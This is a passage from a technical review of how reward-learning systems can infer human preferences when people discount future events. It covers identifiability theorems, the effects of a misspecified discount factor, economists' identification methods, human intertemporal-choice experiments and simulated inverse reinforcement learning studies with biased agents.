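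Skalse and Abate state Theorem 9 for all three kinds of agent, but it fails for some resolute ones. A resolute agent that enters the state at its second step weights the two changes by 1/2 and 1/3, so they no longer cancel. Suppose the agent can face the same decision at its first or second step, choosing between 0 and a reward a followed by a reward b. Its behaviour then reveals both a + b/2 and a/2 + b/3, which together determine a and b. Variation in timing removes the ambiguity here, as it does for features that occur at several dates.

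### What changes with comparisons

These theorems apply to observed policies. An overseer who compares trajectories can reveal more. The trajectories are already complete, so the overseer doesn't have to predict later choices, and the difference between naive and sophisticated agents disappears. The designers can also choose where each segment starts and stops.

In the gym example, suppose the overseer compares five segments with going home, and the learner works out each difference in value from the log odds.

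| Segment | Difference in value from going home |
|---|---|
| buy | −1 |
| buy, exercise | −9 |
| buy, exercise, enjoy the benefits | 1 |
| exercise | −16 |
| exercise, enjoy the benefits | −1 |

The first three comparisons show that buying contributes −1, exercise −8 and the benefits 10. Each event occurs at only one date in these segments, so a learner could explain the answers with no discounting and rewards of −1, −8 and 10. The last two comparisons move exercise and its benefits one step closer, where they contribute −16 and 15. Exercise counts half as much one step away as it does immediately, so D(1) = 1/2. The benefits contribute 15 at one step away, so their reward is 30 and D(2) = 10/30 = 1/3. These five kinds of comparison are enough to recover the whole reward function and all three discount weights.

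A naive agent's behaviour in the same gym reveals only two numbers: the value of the best plan at the start and its value after buying, both relative to going home. The overseer's comparisons reveal more, provided the overseer measures delay from the first step of the segment and ignores whatever would happen after the last one. An overseer who penalises the segment "exercise" less because benefits normally follow would give misleading answers.

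Knowing the rewards is also not enough to train a policy. If the designers use the correct rewards of −1, −16 and 30 with an exponential δ of 0.5, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 7.5 = −1.5, so the trained system goes home. If they use the incorrect rewards of −1, −8 and 10 with no discounting, the system buys and exercises, which is what the overseer preferred at the start. But after buying, the overseer would rather go home, and the system would still exercise. The comparisons record both preferences, and the designers have to decide which one the system should follow.

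### A slightly wrong discount factor

Even if the agent discounts exponentially, the learner may assume the wrong δ. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no learner that does so can guarantee that the learned reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. They presumed that similar discount factors would at least give similar results.

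Their later work shows that this is not true in the worst case. For example, an agent might choose between stopping, for a reward of 0, and continuing, for a reward of a now and b one step later. Suppose the agent has δ = 0.99 and values continuing at 1. A learner that assumes δ = 0.98 could infer a = 981 and b = −1,000, which fit perfectly because 981 − 980 = 1. At the agent's true δ, these rewards make continuing worth 981 − 990 = −9, which reverses the preference. A more accurate guess of δ = 0.989 doesn't rule this out, because the learner could infer a = 9,891 and b = −10,000, which also give −9 at the true δ. The error in the value of continuing is the error in δ multiplied by b, and the data don't limit b.

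If the learner assumes the correct δ, every pair of rewards that fits the behaviour also gives the right value of 1. The pairs differ only by potential shaping, which adds reward at one step and subtracts a compensating amount at the next. These two amounts cancel after discounting with the correct δ, but not with the wrong one.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that this affects every behavioural model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged. These include the three most common models, in which the agent always acts optimally, chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability, or maximises the sum of its reward and a bonus for acting unpredictably.

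A STARC metric measures the error by giving two reward functions a distance between 0 and 1. For each one, the calculation first finds the smallest reward function that differs from it only in ways that never affect how it ranks policies, such as potential shaping. It then scales both results to length 1 and takes half the distance between them. A distance of 0 means the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means the opposite order. The distance also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from optimising one reward function instead of the other.

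In any environment where actions matter, a learner with the wrong δ cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, however small the error in δ. Skalse and Abate describe reward functions at this distance as nearly orthogonal. By their formula, though, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and a right angle would give 0.71. A distance of 0.5 is therefore somewhat less severe than they suggest, but still large.

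Similar theorems hold for two other mistakes. Assuming slightly wrong probabilities for what each action leads to has the same effect as assuming the wrong δ. A tiny error in the observed policy can be even worse, because a very weak preference and its opposite both produce nearly random behaviour. But in the second and third models, any mistake about how noisy the agent is is harmless, because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward.

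The result on δ is less damaging if the designers use the learned reward only in the environment where they learned it, and with the same wrong δ. In the example above, a system trained with a = 981, b = −1000 and δ = 0.98 values continuing at 1, as the agent does. The errors in the reward and in δ cancel, so the system's optimal policy is also optimal for the agent. They no longer cancel when the designers correct δ, or move the reward to an environment where the two payments can occur separately or further apart.

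Skalse and Abate note that their definition of robustness is a worst case, so a single pair of reward functions is enough to violate it, even if the learner would do well on most others. They call STARC metrics "quite strong" and think other measures might allow weaker guarantees. Knowing more about the true reward could also help. If it rewards only a single transition, for example, δ doesn't affect which policies are optimal.

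A preference for small rewards would also help in some cases. In the example, the smallest rewards that fit at δ = 0.98 are about 0.51 and 0.50. At the true δ, they make continuing worth 1.005, which is almost exactly right for this decision. But if the agent's true rewards are −989 and 1,000, which together are worth 1 at the true δ, the learner's estimate of each reward is far off.

Another possible remedy is to learn the behavioural model from the same data as the reward. Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites impossibility results by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. These results show that a learner looking for the simplest combination of reward and behavioural model always has degenerate solutions available, such as one in which the agent wanted to do exactly what it did.

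A wrong δ is hard to detect from behaviour because it can fit the observed policy perfectly. It is easier to detect from comparisons of segments with varied timing, because a wrong discount function then leaves an approximation error that becomes visible with more data. In the gym example, no exponential function fits all five comparisons.

### How economists separate the two

Economists face the same problem when they estimate dynamic discrete choice models. These models describe a person who repeatedly chooses among a few options, where each choice affects later circumstances. The economist infers both utility and discounting from the choices. John Rust showed in 1994 that standard data of this kind do not determine the discount factor.

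*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020, released in 2025) extends this to quasi-hyperbolic discounting. If the person is sophisticated and the utility of one reference option is set to zero, then for any β and δ, exactly one set of utilities reproduces the observed choice probabilities. The proof works backwards from the last period, where choices reveal that period's utilities. With any guess at β and δ, the economist can then calculate how much the future contributes to choices in the period before, and attribute the rest to utility in that period.

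Economists use exclusion restrictions to separate the reward from the discount function. Under such a restriction, an option gives the same immediate utility in two situations that differ in what is likely to happen later. If people choose the option more often in one situation, they must be responding to what they expect later, and the size of the difference shows how much weight they give it. Abbring and colleagues apply this to margarine. The prices of rival brands today help predict future prices, but they don't change how much a household enjoys the brand it buys. The restriction therefore applies to two situations where that brand's price and the household's previous purchase are the same but rival prices differ.

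With three periods, a restriction in the second period determines only the product βδ, the weight the person gives to the last period. A further restriction in the first period separates β from δ, as long as the person's expected later choices respond in the right way. In general, each restriction gives a polynomial equation in β and δ whose coefficients come from the data. Two such equations without a common factor have at most as many shared solutions as the product of their degrees. For restrictions in the first and second of ten periods, that is at most 9 × 8 = 72 pairs of β and δ. As in Chase and Prasad's proof, the argument counts roots, here to limit how many discount functions can explain one set of data.

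Even when only one pair of β and δ remains, the estimates may be poor. In simulations with three periods, Abbring and colleagues could estimate the product βδ precisely but not β and δ separately, because the two have almost interchangeable effects in the equations. They attribute this to exclusion restrictions capturing preference reversals only indirectly. An experimenter can isolate δ by asking about two delayed payments, but an economist with shopping records needs those records to include situations that happen to separate β from δ. Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for people who choose to restrict their own future options, as a sophisticated person with present bias might.

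Exclusion restrictions also depend on an argument about what people value. Fang and Wang (2010), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, studied women's decisions to have a mammogram. They assumed that whether a woman's mother was still alive, or had died after the age of 70, affected the woman's expected health but not how unpleasant she found the procedure. They estimated that the women's β was about 0.72 but that the women expected their future β to be about 0.99, which would make them almost completely naive. But Abbring and colleagues report that the paper's main identification claim has no implications for its model, and that the proof is incorrect and incomplete. The assumption about mothers may be reasonable, but it has not been shown to determine the three parameters.

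Earlier studies relied on specific formulas for utility instead. Fang and Wang cite a study of single mothers' decisions about work and welfare, which estimated β at 0.338 and δ at 0.88. With those values, a payoff a year away has 30% of the weight of an immediate one. The estimates of 0.338 and 0.72 may differ because of the people studied, the decisions they faced or the assumptions made.

Reward learning usually has its own exclusion restriction, because the reward function depends on the state and action but not the date. An event therefore has the same reward at every delay, and designers can get the variation they need by showing it at different points in a segment. The restriction is lost if the state includes a clock or step counter, because the reward function can then give the same event a different reward at each date.

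Schiraldi and Levy (2020), in *Identification of Intertemporal Preferences in History-Dependent Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use variation in the available options instead of restrictions on utility. In a standard model, the order in which a person makes the same choices in the same states carries no information about utility. If earlier choices affect which options are available later, the order does carry information. For exponential discounting, it is enough for one option to be unavailable, even very rarely, with a probability that depends on the person's history going back at least two periods. A simple cost of switching from the last brand therefore doesn't help. The data then determine a single discount factor, and the economist no longer needs to fix the utility of a reference option.

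Identifying quasi-hyperbolic discounting requires more, such as a choice that commits the person only after a delay. Schiraldi and Levy note that a typical field experiment cannot separate β from δ because it offers a commitment contract in only one period.

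## Experiments on how people discount

The guarantees for exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting apply only to overseers who discount in one of those ways. Many people fit none of the three families, and some fit no discount function at all. A shortage of data is rarely the problem when the questions are simple choices between two payments. For an exponential or hyperbolic overseer who never makes a mistake, 74 such questions are enough to learn the discount function. *A large-scale dataset of choice and response-time data in intertemporal choice* alone pools 1,172,644 choices by 11,852 people from 100 studies, or about 99 choices per person.

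### Which curve fits best

Of the two one-parameter formulas, the hyperbolic usually fits better than the exponential. *Four converging measures of temporal discounting* fitted both to each participant's indifference points. For a reward of $100, the hyperbolic curve explained 79.5% of the variance on average and the exponential curve 73.5%. For $10,000, the figures were 69.9% and 65.6%. *Reduced Sensitivity to Sooner Reward During Intertemporal Decision-Making Following Insula Damage* studied people with insula damage and comparison groups, and the hyperbolic curve fitted better in every group and condition.

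*Incidental rewarding cues influence economic decisions in people with obesity* added quasi-hyperbolic discounting and compared the models by the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. The mean was 130.1 for the exponential model, 111.5 for the hyperbolic and 106.5 for the quasi-hyperbolic. The exponential and hyperbolic models have the same number of parameters, so the gap of 18.6 between them means a typical participant's choices were about 11,000 times as probable under the hyperbolic model as under the exponential.

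The formula with the best average fit may still be wrong for many people. Cavagnaro's adaptive experiment compared six models, and each failed to describe some participants. Some people show increasing impatience, meaning that each further period of delay cuts value by a larger proportion than the one before. Neither hyperbolic nor quasi-hyperbolic discounting allows this.

One formula that does is constant sensitivity, D(t) = exp(−(at)^b). It is exponential when b = 1, and impatience decreases with delay when b is below 1 and increases when b is above 1. *Theory as data compression* (2026) contrasts it with a hyperbolic formula that has the same number of parameters but allows only decreasing impatience. The paper fixes the weight of a payment ten periods away at 0.1 and compares the curves that remain possible. These are four of them:

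| Discount function with D(10) = 0.1 | D(1) | D(5) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Constant sensitivity, b = 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Constant sensitivity, b = 2 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

The hyperbolic curve and the curve with b = 0.5 are so close that a person's noisy choices would rarely reveal which is right. *Application of the symbolic regression program AI-Feynman to psychology* used a program to search for formulas that fit the data from one small experiment and found seven candidates.

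Predicting new choices is a harder test of a model than fitting a curve to known ones. In an experiment by Amasino and colleagues, 100 people chose between a smaller amount today, from $0.50 to $9.50, and $10 after a delay of between a day and a year. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) fitted three models to each person and tested them on about 40 of that person's other choices. All three mispredicted a substantial share of those choices. The best two were drift–diffusion models, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough, so a fast answer indicates a strong preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) used 13,793 choices from the same experiment to test whether response times help a preference learner. It describes drift–diffusion as only an approximation to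 how people make these choices.

Both papers score an option by a weighted sum of its amount and its delay, so each day of waiting lowers an option's value by the same dollar amount. If a person is indifferent between $8 today and $10 in 30 days, then $10 in 180 days is worth −$2 under this rule. Some of the prediction errors may therefore come from the scoring rule rather than from inconsistent choices.

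Larger models can predict choices without a discounting formula. *Centaur* (2024) is a language model that its developers fine-tuned on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. For intertemporal choice, they compared it with hyperbolic discounting plus Bradley–Terry errors. Across the experiments as a whole, Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialised models of this kind. But it has no discounting parameter, so even when it predicts well, a designer can't learn from those predictions how much weight a person gives to later events.

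### Present bias for money and for effort

*Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* points out that most of these studies assume value is proportional to money. If $20 is worth less than twice as much as $10 to a person, this assumption makes them look more impatient than they are. In *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, Andreoni and Sprenger introduced a method that estimates both the value of money and the discount function. Participants divide a budget between an earlier and a later date, and whatever they leave for the later date earns interest.

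Suppose an amount x has the value x^a, with a below 1, and money earns interest r over k periods. A quasi-hyperbolic person who divides a budget between today and k periods from now will choose amounts for which

ln(sooner amount/later amount) = (ln β + k·ln δ + ln(1 + r))/(a − 1).

If both dates are in the future, ln β disappears. An experimenter can therefore find a by changing the interest rate, δ by changing the delay between the dates, and β by moving both dates into the future.

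*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. Participants answered 22 questions on average. Some studies paid money, and others asked people to divide tedious work between two dates. After dropping three estimates with outsized influence, Imai and colleagues calculated two averages. One weights each estimate by its precision, and the other also allows β to differ between and within studies.

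| Reward | Estimates | Average β, weighted by precision | Average β, allowing for differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 193 | 0.994 | 0.976 |
| Effort | 24 | 0.907 | 0.880 |
| All | 217 | 0.994 | 0.952 |

For money, an exponential model is therefore close to right on average, at least in this format. For effort, people give all later work about 10% less weight than immediate work. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger had found the same contrast in 2015 in studies of effort and money.

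The effort result rests on only nine studies, and selective reporting may exaggerate it. Imprecise estimates tended to show more present bias than precise ones. This would happen if researchers didn't publish imprecise results in the other direction. Imai and colleagues corrected for selective reporting in three ways and got β values for effort of 0.90, 0.93 and 0.99. They favour the lower two, but 0.99 is statistically indistinguishable from no present bias.

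Estimates of present bias also depend on how soon "immediate" rewards are paid. In Imai and colleagues' data, studies found more present bias for money when they paid these rewards by the end of the session than when they only promised them within the day. *How Soon is Now?* tested this directly with 494 people in Kenya, who received same-day payments either straight after the session or at the close of business. Present bias appeared only when payment came straight after the session, where β was about 0.9. A model with daily periods treats both payments as immediate, so it would average over two different patterns of choice.

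### A test that assumes no formula for value

All of these estimates depend on a formula for the value of money or effort. Blow, Browning and Crawford (2021), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, avoided choosing a formula by testing whether any value function could make a household's spending consistent with a given kind of discounting. They used a Spanish survey in which 3,134 households reported their spending for up to eight consecutive quarters.

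Exponential discounting makes a strong prediction about such data. If a household buys more of a good after its interest-adjusted price falls, the household must also buy more after any larger fall over the same length of time. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is less strict, because how strongly the household favors the present can vary with its remaining wealth.

Blow and colleagues tested each household separately. Their index of predictive success is the share of households that passed minus the share of random spending patterns that would have passed. The last column below is calculated backwards from that index.

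| Model | Households that pass | Random patterns that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Rational choice within each quarter | 93.7% | 92.8% |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 44.5% | 37.0% |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, standard value functions | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Exponential | 2.0% | 1.9% |

Exponential discounting does no better than chance. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting does only 7 percentage points better, and more than half of the households fail its test. For the households that pass, Blow and colleagues estimate β at about 0.84 and δ at about 0.96.

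A household that discounts exponentially can still fail the test, because the test also assumes that households know their future income and prices, and can borrow and save at the same interest rate. For example, the household could fail if it cut its spending after an unexpected pay cut. Blow and colleagues tried to limit this problem by selecting couples with one stable job and studying years when prices were predictable. The data also can't distinguish naive households from sophisticated ones, because the two models allow the same spending patterns.

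### Which assumptions people violate

Kai Ruggeri and colleagues tested five known anomalies on 13,629 people in 61 countries (*The globalizability of temporal discounting*, 2022). They scaled the amounts to local incomes, so Americans, for example, first chose between $500 now and $550 in a year. One of the five anomalies is present bias. The other four are:

- People discount small amounts more steeply than large ones (the magnitude effect).
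- People discount gains more steeply than losses (the sign effect).
- People want more compensation for delaying a payment than they would give up to bring it forward.
- People discount more over a period in total if they consider it in two parts (subadditive discounting).

The team found consistent rates of these anomalies across a diverse sample, and lower-income participants did not differ significantly from the rest. Some of these anomalies are more serious for a learner than others, because they violate different assumptions of the model.

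| Departure | What it breaks | Can unrestricted discounting fit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias, increasing impatience | The formula for D(t) | Yes |
| Magnitude and sign effects | Value in proportion to payoffs | Only with the right value function |
| Subadditive discounting | One fixed weight for each date | No |
| Comparing amounts and delays directly | A separate value for each plan | Not in general |
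| Effects of wording | Choice that depends only on payoffs and dates | No |

If only the formula for D(t) is wrong, a learner that assumes unrestricted discounting, for which V is at most T − 1, will still predict the person well given enough data.

More data alone won't let a discount function fit the magnitude effect. Suppose a person takes 10 now over 15 in a year, but waits a year for 1,500 rather than take 1,000 now. Both questions involve the same dates and the same ratio of amounts, so any set of discount weights predicts the same answer to both. If the two questions are equally common, even a discount function with no restrictions on its shape is wrong half the time. The learner can fit both answers by replacing each amount x with its value v(x), provided v(1,500)/v(1,000) is larger than v(15)/v(10). The remedy considered earlier, a power function x^a, doesn't work because it makes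 both ratios 1.5^a.

The sign effect has the same structure. Suppose someone would rather receive 100 now than 110 next month, and would also rather pay 100 now than 110 next month. If value is proportional to money, the first choice means 110 next month counts for less than 100 now, so this person should postpone the payment. The learner needs a separate value curve for losses, and V is again infinite if the curves can take any shape.

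Subadditive discounting can produce choices that go round in a circle. Daniel Read described the phenomenon in 2001, and he and Marc Scholten later developed a model in which the discount rate depends on the interval between the two payments as well as on the delay. *Discounting and Impatience* (2023) builds on this model. For illustration, suppose a person cuts the value of the later payment by 20% when the payments are six months apart and by 25% when they are a year apart, whatever the starting date. The person then chooses as follows:

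- 70 now over 82 in six months, which is worth 65.6 by comparison
- 82 in six months over 100 in a year, which is worth 80 by comparison
- 100 in a year over 70 now, because the 100 is worth 75 by comparison

No discount function can predict all three choices, and neither can a reward model with a separate score for every option. If the questions are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is one third.

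This person's choices also look hyperbolic when the sooner payment is always immediate. The person discounts a payment by 20% over six months and by only 25% over a year, which suggests that impatience declines with delay. But the discount between six months and a year is also 20%, so the person never reverses a preference as the dates approach. To tell this pattern apart from true hyperbolic discounting, an experiment needs questions in which both payments are delayed.

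Other models leave out discounting and assume that people compare amounts with amounts and delays with delays. Keith Ericson and colleagues proposed one in *Money Earlier or Later?* (2015). Their model calculates the probability that a person chooses the later payment from a weighted sum of the absolute and percentage differences in amount and in time. In choices by more than 900 people, it predicted held-out answers better than the exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic models did.

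Rules like this can also produce circular preferences. Suppose a person waits only if the difference between the two amounts, as a percentage of their average, is more than 63% for each year of waiting. The person prefers 20 in one year to 10 now, and 40 in two years to 20 in one year, since both differences are 67%. But 40 in two years differs from 10 now by 120%, less than the 126% required for two years, so the person takes the 10. Scholten and Read have also reported cases in which people choose an option less often after it improves. No model with positive weights and a value function that increases with money allows that.

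Wording can also change how patient people are, even when the payoffs and dates stay the same. In *Search predicts and changes patience in intertemporal choice* (2017), Reeck notes that people are more patient when asked whether to speed up the later payment than when asked whether to delay the sooner one. People also discount less when a question gives a calendar date instead of a number of days. Bröder and Krauß (2026), in *Nailing down the perceptual explanation of the Date/Delay Effect*, discuss the possibility that a period seems shorter when a date marks its end. *Episodic future thinking reduces temporal discounting in healthy adolescents* reports that imagining future events makes teenagers more patient. A learner that records only the payoffs and dates would model such changes as noise, or as a different discount function for each version of the questionnaire.

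### Preference or difficulty

People may make hyperbolic choices because they care less about waiting when a payment is already far away, or because they find delayed payments hard to evaluate. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tried to separate these explanations in experiments with 1,947 online participants. Each question listed choices between a fixed later payment of about $40 to $50 and earlier payments in steps of $2. Where a participant switched between the two gave their indifference point. Delays ranged from a week to seven years.

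In one experiment, 500 people also valued "atemporal mirrors", which are payments that shrink by 4% a given number of times but arrive immediately. For example, $50 shrunk 12 times is worth 50 × 0.96¹² = $30.64. Nobody has to wait, so any other valuation is a mistake. Participants still undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times.

Enke and colleagues measured the hyperbolic pattern by how much the implied annual discount rate fell with each extra year of delay. It fell by 5.6 percentage points with delays and by 4.8 points with mirrors, or 86% as much. When they fitted quasi-hyperbolic discounting to the mirrors, they recovered the correct δ of 0.96 but a β of 0.85 instead of the correct 1. Participants' valuations of delays and of the matching mirrors were correlated at 0.34.

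Three further findings point the same way:

- In a separate group of 645 people, participants expressed some doubt about 75% of their answers, and gave a different answer to 60% of the lists they saw twice. Where they were certain and consistent, the hyperbolic pattern was only a tenth as strong as elsewhere.
- Doubt and inconsistency also went with a stronger hyperbolic pattern among 500 people who chose between food-delivery vouchers and had a chance of receiving one of their choices.
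- The pattern became stronger when the researchers wrote amounts or delays as arithmetic problems and set a time limit.

Subadditive discounting followed the same pattern. It appeared only among participants who expressed doubt, and it was as strong in mirrors as with delays.

Some present bias seems to be genuine rather than the result of mistakes, but much less than the curve alone would suggest. When Enke and colleagues moved both payments four to six months into the future, the implied annual discount rate fell by 3 to 4 percentage points, which is the reversal that quasi-hyperbolic discounting predicts. The drop was unrelated to participants' doubts, and mirrors showed the opposite effect. In earlier work, Enke and Graeber (2021) found that people who worried about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient, which supports the idea that many people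 would correct some of their impatience.

Critics have focused on a companion experiment, in which Oprea used mirrors to study risk. The blog Data Colada reports a reanalysis in which 75% of the participants made errors on the comprehension questions. The other 25% mostly valued the mirrors correctly but still valued the real lotteries in line with prospect theory, the leading psychological account of risky choice. About 21% of all participants gave incoherent answers, such as paying more for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. According to the blog, confused people tend to answer near the middle of any scale, so they overvalue bad options and undervalue good ones.

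That argument also applies to lists about time. A participant who always switched halfway, at 50% of the later payment, would appear to have an annual discount rate of almost 100% over one month, 50% over a year and 9% over seven years. Such participants would produce a hyperbolic pattern both with delays and with mirrors, and a correlation between the two. Enke and colleagues would count this as an effect of complexity. Their critics could answer that the complexity came from a confusing experiment, and that simple choices between two payments would be less complex. Nobody has yet published the equivalent reanalysis of the data on time.

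In *Oprea response to Banki et al*, Oprea replies that dropping everyone who made a single error greatly overestimates how confused people still were when the experiment began, and denies having assumed that mirrors and lotteries are the same. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that people make similar errors with and without risk, but disagrees that this means their risky choices are not preferences. Economists usually call whatever people choose a preference, rational or not. Wakker adds that researchers have long known of very similar patterns in choices over time.

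This dispute matters little if a system only has to predict answers, but a system that acts on the fitted discount function would build the overseer's mistakes into its plans. More data wouldn't fix this, because Chambers and colleagues' convergence result requires people to choose the option they prefer more than half the time in every question. The average valuations of the mirrors suggest that most people chose the worse option in some questions.

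These errors also differ from the random slips in the earlier examples, which leave the true δ as the best fit. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) proposes a model in which people discount exponentially but choose less reliably when the options are harder to compare. The probability of choosing a plan depends on the two plans' difference in value divided by a measure of how dissimilar they are. A learner could fit this model instead of changing the discount function. The problem probably extends beyond choices about time. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) cites a study of more than 30 experiments in which people who were less certain of their answers also responded less to changes in the question.

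### From payments to behaviour

Two-payment questions can't test whether people add up payoffs across dates, because each option contains only one payment. Someone might prefer payments of 2, 4 and 6 in successive periods to payments of 6, 4 and 2, which is inconsistent with every decreasing discount function, but still answer every two-payment question exactly as an exponential discounter would. Convex budgets let a single option contain two payments, but the usual analysis assumes that their values add up. An overseer who compares trajectories judges many events at once, so a preference for improvement or for a good ending could affect every answer.

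Money is also a poor stand-in for events. People can save or borrow, so they may not benefit from a payment on the day they receive it. Someone who can borrow and save at 5% does best to take the payment with the higher present value at 5%, however impatient they are. The effort experiments avoid this problem and give larger estimates of present bias than the money experiments.

But even in those experiments, participants do the work themselves. An overseer who watches two clips of a robot doesn't have to wait for the events in them, and may not discount the later ones at all. The difficulty of the judgement could still produce a hyperbolic pattern. Enke and colleagues found that both doubt and the spread of answers increased with the number of discounting steps, even in mirrors, where nobody had to wait. If the same is true of trajectories, overseers who compare long ones will respond too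 little to differences in timing, and the learner will fit a discount function to these errors.

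## Experiments on reward learners that assume the wrong discounting

Researchers need to know the true reward to measure how much a wrong discount function distorts a learned one, so they mostly simulate the person. They choose a reward function and a bias, generate behaviour from both, and check what the learner infers. Nearly all of these experiments use demonstrations, in which the simulated person carries out a task, rather than comparisons.

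### Inferring preferences and discounting together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that infers a person's discount function along with their preferences. It learns from the path someone takes through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. The walker discounts a reward at delay t by a factor of 1/(1 + kt), is either naive or sophisticated, and chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so the model can represent donuts as tempting.

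Suppose k = 1, the donuts give 20 on arrival and −10 a step later, and the cafe gives 5 on arrival and 20 a step later. Three steps from the donuts and five from the cafe, the donuts are worth 20/4 − 10/5 = 3 and the cafe 5/6 + 20/7 = 3.7. After two more steps, the donuts are worth 20/2 − 10/3 = 6.7 and the cafe 5/4 + 20/5 = 5.25. A naive walker therefore sets out for the cafe but ends up eating donuts. A learner that didn't allow for reversals would infer a preference for donuts, although the cafe gives 25 in total and the donuts 10.

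Evans and colleagues' learner starts with uniform probabilities over the rewards, k, the amount of noise and the type of walker, and updates them all together. In the main test, the walker chose donuts twice and once took a detour around them to the cafe. The learner assigned a probability of 0.59 to the walker preferring the cafe. A version that assumed the walker was time-consistent inferred a preference for donuts and treated the cafe visit as noise.

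Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% thought the walker preferred the cafe. At most, this is weak evidence that the learner agrees with human judges. The paper's margin of 7 points is one standard error for 50 people. The 95% margin is about 14 points, so people in general may be evenly split.

In a second experiment, Evans and colleagues found that a single walk can be explained in several ways. They asked 71 people to explain one walk in their own words, without telling them what the walker knew or had chosen before. People mentioned false beliefs, such as not knowing that a shop was closed, and simple preferences more often than temptation. The learner also ranked these explanations above temptation.

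Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied the reverse problem, in which the learner knows the reward and infers the discount function. They assumed that the discount function is a generalized hyperbola, D(t) = 1/(1 + kt)^a. One simulated person decides when to switch from spending income to investing it, and another moves along a line between a small reward nearby and a large one far away. When a person switches from one action to another, the two must be equally good at that moment, so the learner looks for values of a and k that make them equally good.

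The true parameters were a = 3 and k = 1 in the first task and a = 5 and k = 1 in the second. Schultheis and colleagues added noise to the switching times and evaluated the mismatch for 121 and 225 parameter pairs, respectively. The mismatch was lowest near the true pair in both tasks, but they gave the learner the correct family of discount functions and used no human data. They also proved that values can become infinite in a task without an end when a is 1 or less, which rules out the ordinary hyperbola.

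The simulated person discounts the future because of a constant risk that the task will end, but doesn't know how large that risk is. The person's estimate of the risk falls as the task continues. With a = 3 and k = 1, it drops from 3 per unit of time at the start to 0.5 after five units. The person therefore plans to spend first and invest later, like the resolute agent in the gym example. A naive person who measured delay afresh at each moment would keep spending as long as the balance and interest rate stayed the same. This method would use the wrong model for that person even if it had the right discount function.

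### What a default assumption costs

In most applications, designers assume that people choose well apart from random errors. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, compared this assumption with learning how a person plans. They used random 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarded squares and gave each learner 8,000 policies, each showing what the simulated person would do throughout one grid. They then computed the best plan for the inferred reward and measured what share of the maximum true reward that plan earned.

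The table below shows three of their learners. The first assumes the person chooses almost perfectly, and it plans exactly. The second assumes the person makes random errors. The third trains on 7,000 policies with known rewards to learn how the person plans, then infers the reward for the other 1,000. The second and third approximate planning with a neural network. The short-horizon person ignores everything beyond a few steps.

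| Simulated person | Assumes almost perfect choices | Assumes random errors | Learns how the person plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98.1% | 73.9% | 86.9% |
| Naive hyperbolic | 96.1% | 74.4% | 91.1% |
| Sophisticated hyperbolic | 96.7% | 77.1% | 91.8% |
| Short horizon | 87.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% |
| Random errors only | 8.7% | 90.7% | 91.4% |
| Naive hyperbolic, with errors | 47.7% | 77.3% | 98.5% |
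| Sophisticated hyperbolic, with errors | 48.0% | 74.5% | 98.8% |
| Short horizon, with errors | 83.4% | 90.8% | 95.6% |

When people made no random errors, ignoring their hyperbolic discounting lowered the first learner's score by only about 2 points. Shah and colleagues suggest that a learner can do well in these grids by finding the best square, which even a biased person often reaches. When people did make random errors, the second learner's score fell from 90.7% to 77.3% for naive people and 74.5% for sophisticated ones, even though it modeled the errors correctly and was wrong only about the discounting.

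The learner that best predicted the naive person's actions inferred a reward that would have been almost useless for training a policy. It was the version that learned the planning and the reward together, without first training on optimal behaviour. It predicted 71% of the person's actions in grids with new walls, but its inferred reward obtained only 2.6% of the maximum. The exact planner predicted just 25% of the same person's actions and obtained 96%. All the prediction scores are kept low because several actions are often equally good.

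Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used a different measure of how much the default assumption harms reward learning. They generated 20 random decision problems with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. Their learner updates a probability for each reward function, and its log loss is −ln of the probability it gives the true one. Before the learner sees any data, its log loss is ln 64 = 4.16.

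For some biases, a learner that assumed only random errors did worse than if it had ignored the data. This can happen because a wrong model makes a learner confident in the wrong reward. Suppose a learner starts with equal odds on two reward functions, and its model makes each observed action three times as likely under the wrong function as under the true one. After ten actions, it gives the true function a probability of 1 in 59,050, and its log loss has risen from 0.7 to 11 and will keep rising with more data of the same kind.

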